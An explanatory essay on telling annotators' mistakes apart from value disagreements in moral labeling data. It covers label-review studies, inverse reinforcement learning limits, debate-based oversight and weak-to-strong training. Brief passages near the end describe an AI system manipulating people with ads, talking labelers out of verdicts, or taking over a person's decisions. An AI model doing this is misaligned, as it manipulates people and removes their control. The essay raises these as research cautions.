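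Chew and colleagues conclude that VariErr fits a model in which each annotator has their own correct answers better than one in which all annotators share a single truth. Their results only partly support this. By their criterion, the variance between writers and between particular pairs of writer and judge should be much larger than the variance between items. The variance was 0.94 for items, 0.23 for pairs and 0.02 for writers, and only the variance between judges (1.16) was larger than that between items. They also acknowledge that two annotators may agree because they share a shortcut or had the same training, and they call their results evidence of valid variation, not proof. The method describes a whole dataset, so a developer cannot use it to identify which labels to correct.

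Harvey and colleagues, who also treat annotation as measurement, recommend checking whether people repeat their own labels and letting them mark an item as impossible to label, but did not test whether these steps separate errors from differences in values. VariErr's annotators answered "I don't know" 331 times in the first round. Weber-Genzel and colleagues set these answers aside, although some may have pointed to underspecified items.

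### Can models find the errors?

If a model could predict which labels annotators would withdraw, developers could avoid a second round of human review. Weber-Genzel and colleagues used several methods to rank the 878 labels from most to least likely to be an error. They scored each ranking by average precision, which is 100 if every error comes before every valid label and 14.7 for a random order.

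| Method | Average precision | Errors in the top 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 14.7 | 15 |
| GPT-3.5, judging the explanations | 17.6 | 21 |
| Datamaps, which flags labels that a small model finds improbable throughout training | 22.8 | 24 |
| GPT-4, judging the explanations | 31.3 | 46 |
| How many of 100 crowdworkers chose the label | 32.5 | 35 |
| How many of the four annotators chose the label | 40.8 | 42 |
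| How often the other annotators approved its explanations | 46.5 | 47 |

GPT-4 did much better than the other models but worse overall than the annotators' colleagues. The best score, 50.4, came from ranking labels by how many of the four annotators had chosen them and using Datamaps to break ties. Even ranking labels by the colleagues' approvals put only about a third of all the errors in the top 100.

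The false alarms are a bigger concern for moral data. GPT-4's top 100 contained 54 labels that were not errors, at least 43 of them from items with more than one valid answer. A developer who deleted everything on the list would remove almost as many legitimate minority readings as mistakes. In the preprints example, GPT-4 gave the "contradiction" explanation a 90% chance of making sense, which matches the view of the two colleagues but not that of the annotator who wrote and later withdrew it.

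*EVADE* (Zuo, Plank and Peng, 2025) tested newer models, two sizes each of Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, all released in 2024. The larger Llama had the best average precision, 26.8. This score can't be compared directly with GPT-4's, because the newer models judged explanations written by models rather than by the annotators. We can't tell from either experiment how well the much stronger models of 2026 would do.

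Three of the four models also explained all three labels for every item, whereas the human annotators had explained an average of 1.76 labels per item. After the two larger models reviewed the explanations, more than two labels per item still remained. If models can defend almost any answer to a question of logic, a plausible model-written defense of a moral verdict is weak evidence that the verdict is sound.

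Zuo and colleagues then checked whether removing errors produces better training data. They trained small models on the VariErr labels and had them predict how 100 crowdworkers had split on other items. Removing the labels that annotators had withdrawn made the predictions worse. Removing the labels that language models had flagged improved one measure of accuracy but mostly did not bring the predicted splits closer to the real ones. These results do not prove that the withdrawn labels were valid, since the crowd's answers also contain mistakes.

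Other researchers study errors in labels that models produce. Xu and colleagues tried to separate those caused by an ambiguous task from those caused by the model's limitations. Two graduate students labeled 40 items for each of four education tasks, such as rating how far a teacher's reply builds on what a student said. If people err at rate h and the model at rate m, Xu and colleagues attribute

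hm / (h + m)

to the task and the rest to the model. GPT-5 made fewer errors than GPT-3.5, but the part attributed to the task changed by less than one percentage point.

The formula itself makes the part attributed to the task change slowly. If people err on 20% of items and a better model cuts its errors from 30% to 20%, that part falls only from 12% to 10%, while the model's part falls from 18% to 10%. The result would be the same even if the better model had learned to resolve every ambiguous item, because the formula does not account for which items people and models got wrong. It also requires an answer key, so it cannot be applied to items like Elif's.

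### Reviewing moral reasons

VariErr's annotators could judge explanations by common standards of logic and word meaning. A moral explanation may also appeal to a value that the reviewer does not share. In that case, self-review shows whether annotators still stand by their own reasons, while peer review shows whether other people accept them.

The table shows how the five labelers in the bakery case, who all answered "unacceptable", might fare.

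| Labeler | Likely explanation | Self-review | Peer review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | The shop could still have sold the bread | Rejects it if she notices the word "unsold" | Careful readers reject it |
| Ben | Bread past its best-before date is unsafe | Approves it unless someone corrects him | People who share his belief approve it, and others reject it |
| Carla | Priya took the bread without paying | Approves it, because it is true | People may approve it without knowing that the wording influenced her |
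| Dev | Priya hid the bread's age | Approves it unless he sees that the item doesn't say so | Some people notice the assumption |
| Elif | Staff should respect the owner's rule | Approves it | Depends on the reviewer's values |

Self-review alone would miss Ben's mistake. Peer reviewers could catch it, but they would also reject Elif's reason if most of them cared more about the wasted bread. The two rejections would look the same in the data. Neither kind of review would detect the framing effect on Carla, because nobody sees the other version of the item.

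VariErr's question, whether an explanation "makes sense", would also need to change, because a reviewer might understand Elif's reason and still think it too weak to justify her verdict. Reviewers who take "makes sense" to mean "is understandable" should approve nearly every sincere explanation, while those who take it to mean "is convincing" are voting on the moral question.

Researchers could instead ask reviewers why they object. A reviewer might say that the explanation misreads the item, depends on a false claim, assumes something the item leaves out, or gives a consideration too much or too little weight. The annotator who wrote the explanation would see objections of the first three kinds and decide whether to change the label. Researchers would record an objection about weight as disagreement and not count it against the label. This would work imperfectly, because Liu and Ditto found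 that people's moral views influence their factual beliefs, so some reviewers would present a clash of values as a factual objection.

### Talking it over

Labelers who review each other's reasons separately cannot reply to objections. *Cicero* (2018) describes a system in which crowdworkers argue in real time over several turns and respond to each other's specific reasons. On a word-association task with right answers, workers' average accuracy rose from 66.7% to 98.8%. In the published version, their accuracy on relation extraction (identifying relationships stated in a text) rose by 16.7 percentage points. Earlier systems, which showed workers general arguments and allowed little discussion, had achieved a gain of 6.8 points.

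Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, studied discussion between workers on an objective and a subjective text-classification task. Whether workers could resolve a disagreement depended on how much they disagreed at the start and why, and on how much and how well they discussed the case. The researchers also found that discussion can make answers more accurate.

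Schaekermann and colleagues' distinction between cases a group resolves and cases it doesn't describes what a particular discussion achieved, not what caused the disagreement. If the amount and quality of discussion affect the outcome, a factual dispute may remain unresolved because people stopped too soon, and a group may agree on a question of values because someone got tired of arguing. We therefore can't assume that the resolved cases were errors and the rest were value disagreements.

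Researchers can check whether discussion moves people toward the truth on tasks with right answers, but when someone changes a moral label, the record doesn't show whether they were persuaded or gave in to pressure. Weber-Genzel and colleagues removed the names from explanations to reduce such group effects, but their annotators could still see how many explanations supported each label. Language models can also create this pressure. Harvey and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which people working with a model adopted its labels even where they would have chosen differently on their own.

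Researchers could estimate the effect of social pressure by randomly dividing labelers into three groups. One group would see only how many people chose each label, another would read the arguments without the numbers, and a third would answer again without seeing either. Everyone would answer in private, and again some weeks later. If the numbers alone changed as many labels as the arguments did, much of the apparent correction would probably be conformity. Lasting changes in the group that read the arguments would be better evidence that the arguments had persuaded people.

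*Judgment Sieve* (2023) gives reviewers more context when an item is ambiguous. Seeing the post that a comment replies to sometimes reverses people's judgment of whether the comment is toxic. When disagreement is the main problem, people discuss the criteria they used and then write a guideline for similar cases. A guideline can settle how to label future items without anyone withdrawing their own label. In the bakery case, Elif might accept a guideline that permits taking unsold food while still thinking that Priya was wrong to do so. A developer who trains a model on labels that follow the guideline should describe them as a compromise, not as corrected judgments.

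### Predicting disagreement over values

Discussion takes a lot of annotators' time, so it would help to predict which items they will disagree about. In *Will Annotators Disagree?*, Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues (2025) tried to do this for arguments that appeal to human values. Their annotators judged which values each argument appealed to, not whether it was right. For example, one argument was that a multi-party political system would bring in fresh ideas. One annotator might connect this with equal opportunity for all, and another with achievement and personal security.

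Homayounirad and colleagues used labels for eight common values from the four annotators whose labeled arguments overlapped most. They called an argument subjective for a given value if the four did not all agree on whether it appealed to that value. They compared two ways of predicting which arguments were subjective.

Models trained to predict each annotator's labels, with disagreement inferred from differences between the predictions, did worse than random guessing. They scored between 0.25 and 0.36 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalizes both false alarms and missed cases, while random guessing scored 0.51. Models trained to predict the disagreement directly did much better. BERT, a small language model, scored 0.70, and a version of Llama with eight billion parameters scored 0.80.

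The models predict disagreement without separating mistakes from valid differences. Under the equal-slips model, the repeated dilemmas imply that each annotator slips 7.6% of the time. If all four annotators had the same settled answer but slipped at that rate, at least one would give a different label on about 27% of arguments. Those arguments would count as subjective even though the annotators' considered views were the same. A model cannot predict purely random slips from the text, so the score of 0.80 suggests that much of the disagreement follows a pattern. That pattern might come from different interpretations or from a systematic error, such as one annotator misunderstanding the definition of a value.

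Homayounirad and colleagues propose using the predictions to decide which arguments need more annotations, or where a moderator should ask participants to explain themselves. The flagged items could also go through a review like VariErr's, which would give annotators a chance to withdraw mistaken labels.

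## Can behavior alone tell a mistake from a value?

Repeated labels, answers to reworded items, reactions to corrected facts and withdrawn explanations are all records of what people did. To decide which labels were mistakes, a researcher also needs some idea of what the labelers wanted. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that even a complete record of behavior is not enough to determine this.

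The result comes from work on inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine observes how a person behaves and infers what the person wants. A machine that knew what people want could pursue their goals better than they do, instead of copying their mistakes along with the rest of their behavior. The result applies to moral labels because giving a label is also a choice.

### Splitting behavior into wants and planning

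Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person in three parts. The policy, π, is what the person would do in every possible situation. The reward function, R, scores how much the person wants each action in each situation. The planner, p, turns the reward function into actions and contains all the person's reasoning, biases and slips. A planner and a reward function fit the person's behavior if p(R) = π.

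This equation has too many solutions, because any reward function satisfies it when paired with a planner that ignores the rewards and always produces π. Collecting more labels cannot rule out these pairs, since π already covers every situation, including items the labeler has never been shown.

Suppose a labeler judges three versions of the bakery case, in which an employee gives bread to a hungry neighbor and the shop has no rule against taking unsold bread. The labeler answers "unacceptable" when the bread is a day past its best-before date, "acceptable" when it is unsold but fresh, and "unacceptable" when a customer has already paid for it. These answers fit four different splits between the labeler's values and mistakes.

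| Split | What the labeler wants | How they choose labels | Labels that would serve them best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly rational | To give exactly these labels | They pick the label they want most | Unacceptable, acceptable, unacceptable |
| Perfectly anti-rational | To give the opposite labels | They pick the label they want least | Acceptable, unacceptable, acceptable |
| Indifferent | Nothing | They give these labels whatever the rewards are | Any |
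| Mistaken about dates | To approve gifts of safe bread that nobody else owns | They reason well but think that old bread is unsafe | Acceptable, acceptable, unacceptable |

The last row describes Ben. Another labeler might give the same three labels because she thinks offering people old bread is insulting. In that case, the perfectly rational split would be the right one. A developer should change one of Ben's labels but none of hers.

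Three items with two possible labels each have eight possible answer keys, and each key fits this labeler if the planner errs wherever the key and the labels differ. There are infinitely many reward functions, because a score can be any number between −1 and 1. Some of this ambiguity is harmless. For example, doubling every score doesn't change what the person prefers. But the difference between the rational and anti-rational splits affects every label.

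A machine that guesses a person's reward function wrong can do very badly. Armstrong and Mindermann measure this as regret, the gap between the best achievable result and the machine's result, both judged by the person's real reward function. Using earlier work by Tom Everitt and colleagues, they point out that whatever the machine does, some reward function makes its regret at least half as large as the worst regret possible. The person's behavior doesn't rule out any reward function, so it can't rule out that one.

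### Why the simplest split does not help

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a split by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. They argue that the bizarre splits need shorter programs than the sensible one.

1. Running the planner on the reward function reproduces the behavior. No split that fits can therefore be much shorter than the shortest program for the behavior itself.
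2. Each extreme split needs only that program and a few more instructions. The indifferent split, for example, adds a reward of zero for everything and an instruction to ignore it.
3. A sensible split has to specify how strongly each bias affects each choice. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the influence seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of these people's biases would have to include such details.
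4. Reversing both the planner and the reward function produces the same behavior again, since picking the worst option by reversed scores means picking the best by the original ones. The reversal adds very little to the program, so simplicity cannot tell what a person wants from the exact opposite.

A rule such as "condemn gifts of unsafe bread or other people's bread, and treat old bread as unsafe" takes less space than a list of the thousand labels it summarizes. This does not favor the sensible split, because a program for the rational split can contain the same rule plus an instruction to treat every resulting verdict as wanted. With a rule this simple, the sensible split may be about as short as the extreme ones, but a tie would not single it out.

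Parts of the argument are unproven. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the sensible split is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a "reasonable" language, a term with no agreed definition, and they only conjecture that sensible splits are long. The reversal argument is firmer because it needs only a language in which a minus sign adds little to a program's length. Armstrong and Mindermann also considered counting a program's running time as well as its length, but this did not solve the problem.

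*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post by one of the paper's authors, compares rival splits to two physical theories that always make the same predictions. Which theory is right makes no practical difference. But a developer who wants to improve on the labels has to act on one split, and the rational and anti-rational splits lead to opposite labels for all three gifts of bread.

### The assumptions behind the tests

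Armstrong and Mindermann leave open the possibility of separating mistakes from values. People regularly judge each other's rationality and often agree, so they must share beliefs about which desires are likely and what counts as a sensible way to pursue them. Armstrong and Mindermann call these beliefs normative assumptions. They compare their result to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without an extra premise.

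Behavior becomes informative once we add such a premise. If we assume that people never deliberately choose the label they want least, we can rule out the anti-rational split. If we also assume that nobody wants to condemn a gift because of a false belief about food safety, then learning that Ben holds the belief is enough to identify his mistake.

Each of the empirical methods for finding errors in labels depends on an assumption of this kind.

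| Method | Assumption | A labeler it would misjudge |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating items | A person's most frequent answer is the real one | Someone who usually hurries and would stand by the rarer answer |
| Changing the wording or order | Wording and order give no reason to change a verdict | Someone whom an earlier item reminded of something important |
| Correcting facts | A verdict should depend on the facts, whatever the labeler believed | Someone who thinks loyalty requires believing a friend is innocent |
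| Asking for self-review | An answer endorsed on reflection outranks the first answer | Someone whom a clever argument has talked out of a sound first impression |

Information about how someone reached a decision can also help. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Only four tens could beat her hand, but Bob is betting confidently. Alice calls, matching his bet. Her call fits two goals that are exact opposites in this hand. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that Bob is unlikely to have the tens, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have concluded from his confidence that he has them.

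An observer who could read the procedure in Alice's head might find that it estimates her chances from the cards and calls when they are good, which would suggest that she wants the money. But the observer would first have to know which part of the procedure represents the cards and which represents Bob's behavior, and that is hard to establish in a human brain. Labelers' written explanations give researchers a rougher view of the labelers' procedure, but researchers can use these explanations only if they trust people's reports about their own thinking.

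### The economists' dispute over true preferences

Economists have had a similar dispute about ordinary choices. In 1990 Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler reported an experiment in which some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money, while others were given the mug and said at which prices they would sell it. The median valuation was $3.12 among the choosers and $7.12 among the sellers, although everyone could leave with either the mug or the money. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) observes that the difference seems irrational, but that this does not show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low.

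Many behavioral economists try to work out what people would have chosen if they had reasoned without error. Infante and colleagues call this preference purification and describe several versions.

- Sunstein and Thaler, who advocate "nudging" people toward better choices, ask what people would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control.
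- Bernheim and Rangel rely on preferences that stay the same when irrelevant circumstances change, much as the consistent-judge method does with labels. They also suggest discarding choices that people made when their attention or reasoning was impaired.
- Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker consider a doctor choosing a treatment for an unconscious patient who once gave inconsistent answers to a survey about health risks. They estimate how far the patient overweights losses and distorts probabilities, remove both biases, and recalculate. This assumes that expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk, is the right one for the patient.
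- Kőszegi and Rabin infer people's beliefs from the bets they accept, assuming that they prefer more money to less. They then work out what these people would have chosen with accurate beliefs.

Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plain mistakes. Energy companies sometimes sell an identical product under different tariffs, and customers often fail to find the cheapest. Economists can reasonably assume that these customers wanted to pay less, because price ranks the tariffs independently of anyone's opinion, whereas mugs have no such ranking. Ben's mistake is like the customers', since the meaning of a best-before date does not depend on what he thinks.

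Infante and colleagues argue that purification treats every person as if they contained an "inner rational agent" with complete and consistent preferences, trapped in a faulty psychological shell. To test this idea, they imagine Joe, who picks cake or fruit depending on which the cafeteria displays more prominently. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings along with the intelligence of Einstein, a perfect memory, all available information and the self-control of Gandhi. He knows exactly how much he would enjoy the cake and how much the fruit would improve his health.

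Even so, these facts may not determine which is better overall. If they don't, SuperReasoner breaks no rule of good reasoning by choosing the more prominent one, just like Joe. If rationality required a fixed ranking, SuperReasoner would have to make one up, and nothing suggests that Joe already had that ranking.

Some labelers may be in Joe's position, perhaps including some of the philosophers whose answers to the disease problem depended on its wording. If they had no settled view, neither answer was a mistake, and more time or information would not have revealed a true answer.

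The philosopher Daniel Hausman, whose defense of purification they had also criticized, replied that his view differed from that of the behavioral economists. In *On the Econ within* (2016), Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden acknowledged that he does not fully endorse the approach they had criticized. *The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification by distinguishing procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. Purification based on structural rationality does not need a hidden reasoner.

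This makes purification more plausible, but coherence alone does not determine the mug's value. A student who values it at $3.12 in both situations is as consistent as one who values it at $7.12 in both. Carla would likewise be consistent whichever of her two verdicts on Priya she kept.

### Modeling human error or working around it

AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue what people want, disagree about whether the systems need a detailed model of human error. Inverse reinforcement learning often uses a very simple model called noisy rationality. It assumes that people choose an option with probability proportional to the exponential of its value, so they usually pick good options and occasionally pick bad ones at random.

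Noisy rationality can account for a lapse like Ana's but not for a false belief like Ben's. Suppose Ben condemns five gifts of old bread in a row, and the machine assumes he slips 7.6% of the time, the rate estimated from the repeated dilemmas. The chance of five slips in a row is about one in 400,000, so the machine will infer that he objects to old bread as such. Each time he repeats the mistake, the machine will become more confident that it reflects a value.

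Armstrong and Mindermann review work in which Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman model particular biases, such as giving too much weight to the near future, and estimate them together with a person's preferences. In an interview with Filan (2020), Rohin Shah discussed his attempt to learn people's biases from data at the same time as their goals. Armstrong and Mindermann call one such method promising. It starts with a noisily rational model of the planner, then adapts the model to fit a person's systematic errors. Starting there relies on the normative assumption that people are roughly good at getting what they want.

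*Can we trust the judge* proposes modeling the biases of human judges with signal detection theory, which separates how well someone can tell two kinds of case apart from how readily they say "yes". Researchers can measure the two only if they know which kind each case is, so they cannot use the method on items like Elif's.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, regards the error model as the central difficulty. He imagines having unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. Even then, he thinks, the problem of finding any reasonable approximation of what that person wants is wide open. Predicting people perfectly only allows a machine to imitate them perfectly. To do better, it has to discard some of their behavior, and predictive accuracy does not show which parts. He accepts that simple error models can work in narrow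 tasks such as driving from one place to another, but doubts that they would suffice for designing a city or setting good policies.

Geoffrey Irving, of the UK's AI Security Institute, has looked for methods that do not require a model of where people make mistakes. His proposal uses debate, in which AI systems argue over a difficult claim and a person judges only some of the simpler questions it depends on. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), he assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, without assuming which ones, and adds a rule to the debate.

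1. Alice, one of the AI systems, argues that a statement is true, and Bob, the other, tries to refute it.
2. Bob chooses some questions on which he may replace the human's answers with any he likes. They can make up at most a fraction ε of all questions.
3. Alice can win only with an argument that survives these replacements.

Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely questions and ε is 1%, so Bob can replace ten answers. If Alice's argument depends on one human judgment, he replaces it and wins. If it depends on 25 separate judgments and needs a majority of them, he can overturn ten and still lose 15 to 10.

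The method does not need to know whether people err because of tiredness, wording or false beliefs, but Armstrong and Mindermann's result still applies to it. Limiting the error rate is also a normative assumption, though a small one. In the bakery example, allowing at most one error in three items leaves four of the eight answer keys: the labeler's own and the three that differ from it on one item. This limit rules out the anti-rational key, which differs on all three items, but allows both the key that corrects Ben and the one that leaves the labels unchanged.

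Irving also points out that measuring ε is difficult because people might make few errors on the questions they normally face but many on the strange questions that debaters might steer toward. In a comment on his post, Wei Dai asked how anyone could check the error rate without knowing the right answers. Irving replied that larger teams with more expertise and time can sometimes answer more accurately, which would provide some evidence. He also suggested, without enthusiasm, that developers could raise ε until the system stops making progress and then lower it slightly.

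Neither suggestion works well for value disagreements. A larger team may know more about bread, but it has no special authority over how to weigh the owner's rule against the waste. Two judges who disagree on a tenth of the items also can't both have a very low error rate, because at least one of them must be wrong on at least 5% of the items under any single answer key.

Irving also co-wrote a more pessimistic paper about using AI systems for alignment research, *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026). It discusses "fuzzy tasks", which have no clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. The paper warns that debate may fail on such tasks because nobody has a good way to combine correlated pieces of evidence. In the example with 25 judgments, Alice's argument is much weaker than it looks if most of the judgments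 come from one misunderstanding.

Some researchers don't assume there is a fixed set of values to recover. *Value learning in the absence of ground truth* gives the example of leaving a party early, which is usually fine but probably not at your sister's bachelorette party. A different verdict in a new context need not be a mistake. The post also discusses a theory by Louis Narens and Brian Skyrms about cases like two people wanting the last cookie. The two people have no common scale for comparing how much each would enjoy it, so whatever they agree on is a convention that could have been different. If some moral labels record conventions like this, a developer can train a model to follow them but has no grounds for calling a different answer an error.

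### Is a retraction just another choice?

The own-standards test leaves the decision to the labeler, but formally it still depends on other people's assumptions. A person's policy covers every situation, including the one in which a researcher explains best-before dates to Ben and asks him to look again. If he now answers "acceptable", the perfectly rational split still fits, because he may have wanted to condemn the gift before the explanation and to approve it afterward. A split in which his first answer was right and he gave in to the researcher also fits.

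Armstrong and Mindermann also doubt that people's views of their own rationality can separate mistakes from values. The order of questions can change how people assess their own values, and people are partly blind to their own biases. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study by Slovic and Tversky, whose participants disagreed about the rational answer to a problem known as the Allais paradox. When the researchers argued for one answer, some participants changed their minds.

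Infante and colleagues describe how the statistician Leonard Savage had changed his own mind about the same problem, which consists of a choice between Gambles 1 and 2 and another between Gambles 3 and 4. Savage restated the choices as a lottery with 100 tickets.

| Ticket drawn | Gamble 1 | Gamble 2 | Gamble 3 | Gamble 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500,000 | $0 | $500,000 | $0 |
| 2 to 11 | $500,000 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 | $2,500,000 |
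| 12 to 100 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 | $0 |

Savage, like many people, had preferred Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. In the table, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same in both gambles of a pair. Tickets 1 to 11 pay the same in Gamble 1 as in Gamble 3, and the same in Gamble 2 as in Gamble 4. Under his own theory, he therefore had to choose either Gambles 1 and 3 or Gambles 2 and 4. He switched to Gamble 3 and regarded his earlier choice as an error, though he still felt drawn to Gamble 4.

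Savage was sincere in his retraction and gave a reason, but the retraction depended on his commitment to the theory. Someone who cares about the certainty of winning $500,000 in Gamble 1 could study the same table and keep both original choices. The theory would also have allowed Savage to keep Gamble 4 and switch from Gamble 1 to Gamble 2.

A retraction is therefore one more choice to interpret, and giving it priority over the first label is a normative assumption. This assumption is easier to defend than most, because the labeler decides what counts as a mistake and can give a reason that others can check. *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9* describes a later proposal by Armstrong with a similar priority. He would collect a person's many small preferences, sort them into levels with preferences about other preferences higher up, and combine them from the top down.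 Ben's wish not to condemn people because of false beliefs would then outrank his verdict on the bread.

Retractions are harder to trust when a capable model obtains them. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a system might show people manipulative advertisements and infer from the resulting purchases that people really like the product. A model that talked labelers out of their verdicts could make the same error by treating the retractions as evidence that the verdicts were mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann also show that a machine that tries to maximize an imperfectly rational person's reward function can do better, by its own measure, by taking over the person's decisions.

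Researchers can check how much a retraction depends on how they obtained it. They could randomly vary whether labelers hear a correction from a person or a model, whether it comes before or after an opposing argument, and which answer the speaker seems to favor. If labelers like Ben withdraw their labels under every condition, the fact itself probably caused the retractions. If labelers like Elif withdraw theirs under only some conditions, the researchers have found another framing effect and have no reason to treat either answer as final. The check assumes that the fact matters and the manner of delivery does not, though few labelers are likely to object to that.

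## Weak-to-strong training with different kinds of label error

Developers can't recheck every label with the person who gave it, but training might correct some errors without anyone having to find them. A strong student that ends up more accurate than its weak supervisor must have avoided some of the supervisor's errors. How many it avoids depends partly on the kind of error, since students tend to correct errors that follow no pattern and copy those that are easy to predict.

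### Equal accuracy, different errors

In their main experiments, Burns and colleagues used the mistakes their small language models happened to make. In an appendix, they designed the mistakes themselves to test how the type of error affects the student.

The researchers began with SciQ, a set of science questions. A mid-sized model from the GPT-4 family represented each question internally as a list of numbers, and they fitted simple classifiers to these lists. The weak supervisors could use only the first part of each list, while the student could use all of it. The student could therefore compute anything its supervisor could, including its mistakes. The researchers trained the supervisors on 10,000 examples, then prepared labels for another 13,000 in three ways.

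1. They kept the supervisor's own labels. The student did hardly better than its supervisor. It also agreed with the supervisor more often than the supervisor was right, so it must have copied some of the mistakes.
2. They took correct labels and flipped some at random until these were as inaccurate as the supervisor's. The student became substantially more accurate than its labels.
3. They took the labels of a supervisor that used 300 of the numbers and flipped some of these at random. The student ended up about as accurate as that supervisor had been before the flips.

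A student can learn the correct labels despite random flips because it cannot predict which labels were flipped. Suppose someone flips 25% of the labels at random. Among similar items whose correct label is "wrong", about 75% still have that label. A student that fits these labels as well as it can will predict "wrong" with 75% probability, so choosing the likelier answer gives the correct verdict every time. This works only if the student sees enough similar items and fewer than half of the labels are flipped.

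The mixture of both kinds of error is the closest to real moral labels. Ben, who thinks bread past its best-before date is unsafe, also sometimes presses the wrong key. A student trained on his labels would probably learn to condemn every gift of old bread, including those he approved by pressing the wrong key.

Burns and colleagues then moved to several other datasets. They again started from correct labels and flipped as many as a weak model would have got wrong, but chose them by different rules:

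- random items;
- the longest texts, or the shortest;
- the items on which the ceiling model, the one trained on correct labels, was least confident;
- the items that the ceiling model got right with the most confidence.

The students' results varied widely even though all of these label sets were equally accurate, and the training curves suggest why. Students trained on labels with random flips often kept improving throughout, while those trained on a real weak model's labels often improved at first and then got worse as they learned its errors. When the flips fell on the longest texts, students got worse much sooner, presumably because length is easy to detect.

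In the most extreme test, the researchers added the weak label to the end of each question, with text such as "I think this is correct. What do you think?", so the student could copy its supervisor by reading it. The average performance gap recovered (PGR) was 0.2%, compared with about 20% on the original tasks.

Larger students copied their supervisors' mistakes less often than smaller students did, but Burns and colleagues warn that this trend may not hold when humans are the supervisors. Their students had not learned to predict the mistakes of the small language models that supervised them. Language models do learn from enormous amounts of human writing, so a capable model has read many people's opinions about old bread and may easily predict Ben's mistake.

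### The confidence loss

To help students resist their supervisors' mistakes, Burns and colleagues changed the loss, the number that training tries to make as small as possible. Ordinary training penalizes a student only for departing from the weak label. The confidence loss also penalizes it for departing from its own best guess:

L = (1 − α) · CE(f(x), w(x)) + α · CE(f(x), h(x))

For a moral item x, f(x) would be the probability the student gives to "wrong", and w(x) the probability the weak supervisor gives. w(x) is a soft label, meaning one that records a probability or a share of people instead of a single verdict. The term h(x) is the student's own answer hardened, meaning rounded to 0 or 1. CE is cross-entropy, a measure of mismatch between two probabilities. The weight α starts at 0 and rises over the first fifth of training to 0.5, or to 0.75 for the largest students.

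The formula trains the student toward a single target, (1 − α) · w(x) + α · h(x). Suppose the supervisor gives "wrong" a probability of 20% and the student gives it 70%, which hardens to 100%. Ordinary training pulls the student toward 20%. With α at 0.5 the target is 60%, and with α at 0.75 it is 80%, so the student can keep predicting "wrong".

On language tasks, with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%, and students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes. It did slightly worse than ordinary training when the student was small. It also helped little when the question contained the weak label, where PGR averaged 4.6%.

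The method relies on the student's inclinations. On a science question, these probably come from knowledge gained in earlier training. On a moral item, the student might lean toward "acceptable" because it has learned what a best-before date means, or because its training texts mostly give more weight to avoiding waste than to an owner's rules. The confidence loss would strengthen this inclination whatever its source, but it corrects a mistake only when the inclination comes from understanding the date.

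### Misfit and gain

A student that outgrows its labels has to disagree with some of them. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a link between that disagreement and the student's improvement. They define misfit as the average squared difference between the trained student's answers and the weak labels, and measure error as the average squared difference from the true answers. Under their assumptions,

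student's error ≤ weak supervisor's error − misfit.

If the supervisor's error is 0.30 and the misfit is 0.10, the student's error is at most 0.20. The argument is geometric.

1. The student can learn only certain functions, and training finds the one closest to the weak labels.
2. The true answers are assumed to be among the functions it can learn.
3. The labels, the student and the truth then form a triangle, in which the angle at the student is at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras' theorem, or its extension to wider angles, the squared distance from the labels to the truth is at least the sum of the other two squared distances.

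Informally, any part of the labels that the student cannot express is not part of the truth, so leaving it out is an improvement. If the student can reproduce the labels perfectly, misfit is zero and the theorem guarantees no gain. This fits the SciQ test, where students gained little from a supervisor they could easily imitate. Charikar and colleagues checked the result on artificial data and three datasets of molecular properties, such as solubility, and found that the gain almost exactly equaled the misfit.

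The theorem assumes that each item has a single true answer, given by a function that the student can learn. It also assumes that the set of learnable functions is convex, meaning that a blend of any two of them is also learnable, as when a developer trains only the last layer of a network. The answers must be numbers, and the measure of error must be squared error. Charikar and colleagues' second theorem allows for a student that can only closely approximate the true function and is trained on a limited number of labels, but it adds extra error terms.

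The most important assumption is that the student can express the truth. When the researchers had the weaker model learn from the stronger one instead, misfit measured how much accuracy the student lost. In another test, with little data for early training, the larger network was the weaker of the two. A developer who sees a model disagree with its labelers therefore can't tell from the disagreement alone whether it has become more accurate than they are or failed to learn from them.

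Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extended the result to classification, which is closer to moral verdicts. Their method combines many versions of the student's last layer, because a single version usually does not satisfy the convexity assumption. It also reverses the usual comparison by measuring how unlikely the student's answers are under the supervisor's predictions.

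The reversal would change how a student combines conflicting opinions. Suppose one labeler gives "wrong" a probability of 90%, another gives it 20%, and the student cannot tell which label came from whom. Ordinary training makes the student predict the average, 55%. The reversed version makes it average the log odds, which gives 60%. Both are reasonable ways to merge two views, and nobody would choose between them on moral grounds, but the choice of loss can affect how much each person's opinion counts.

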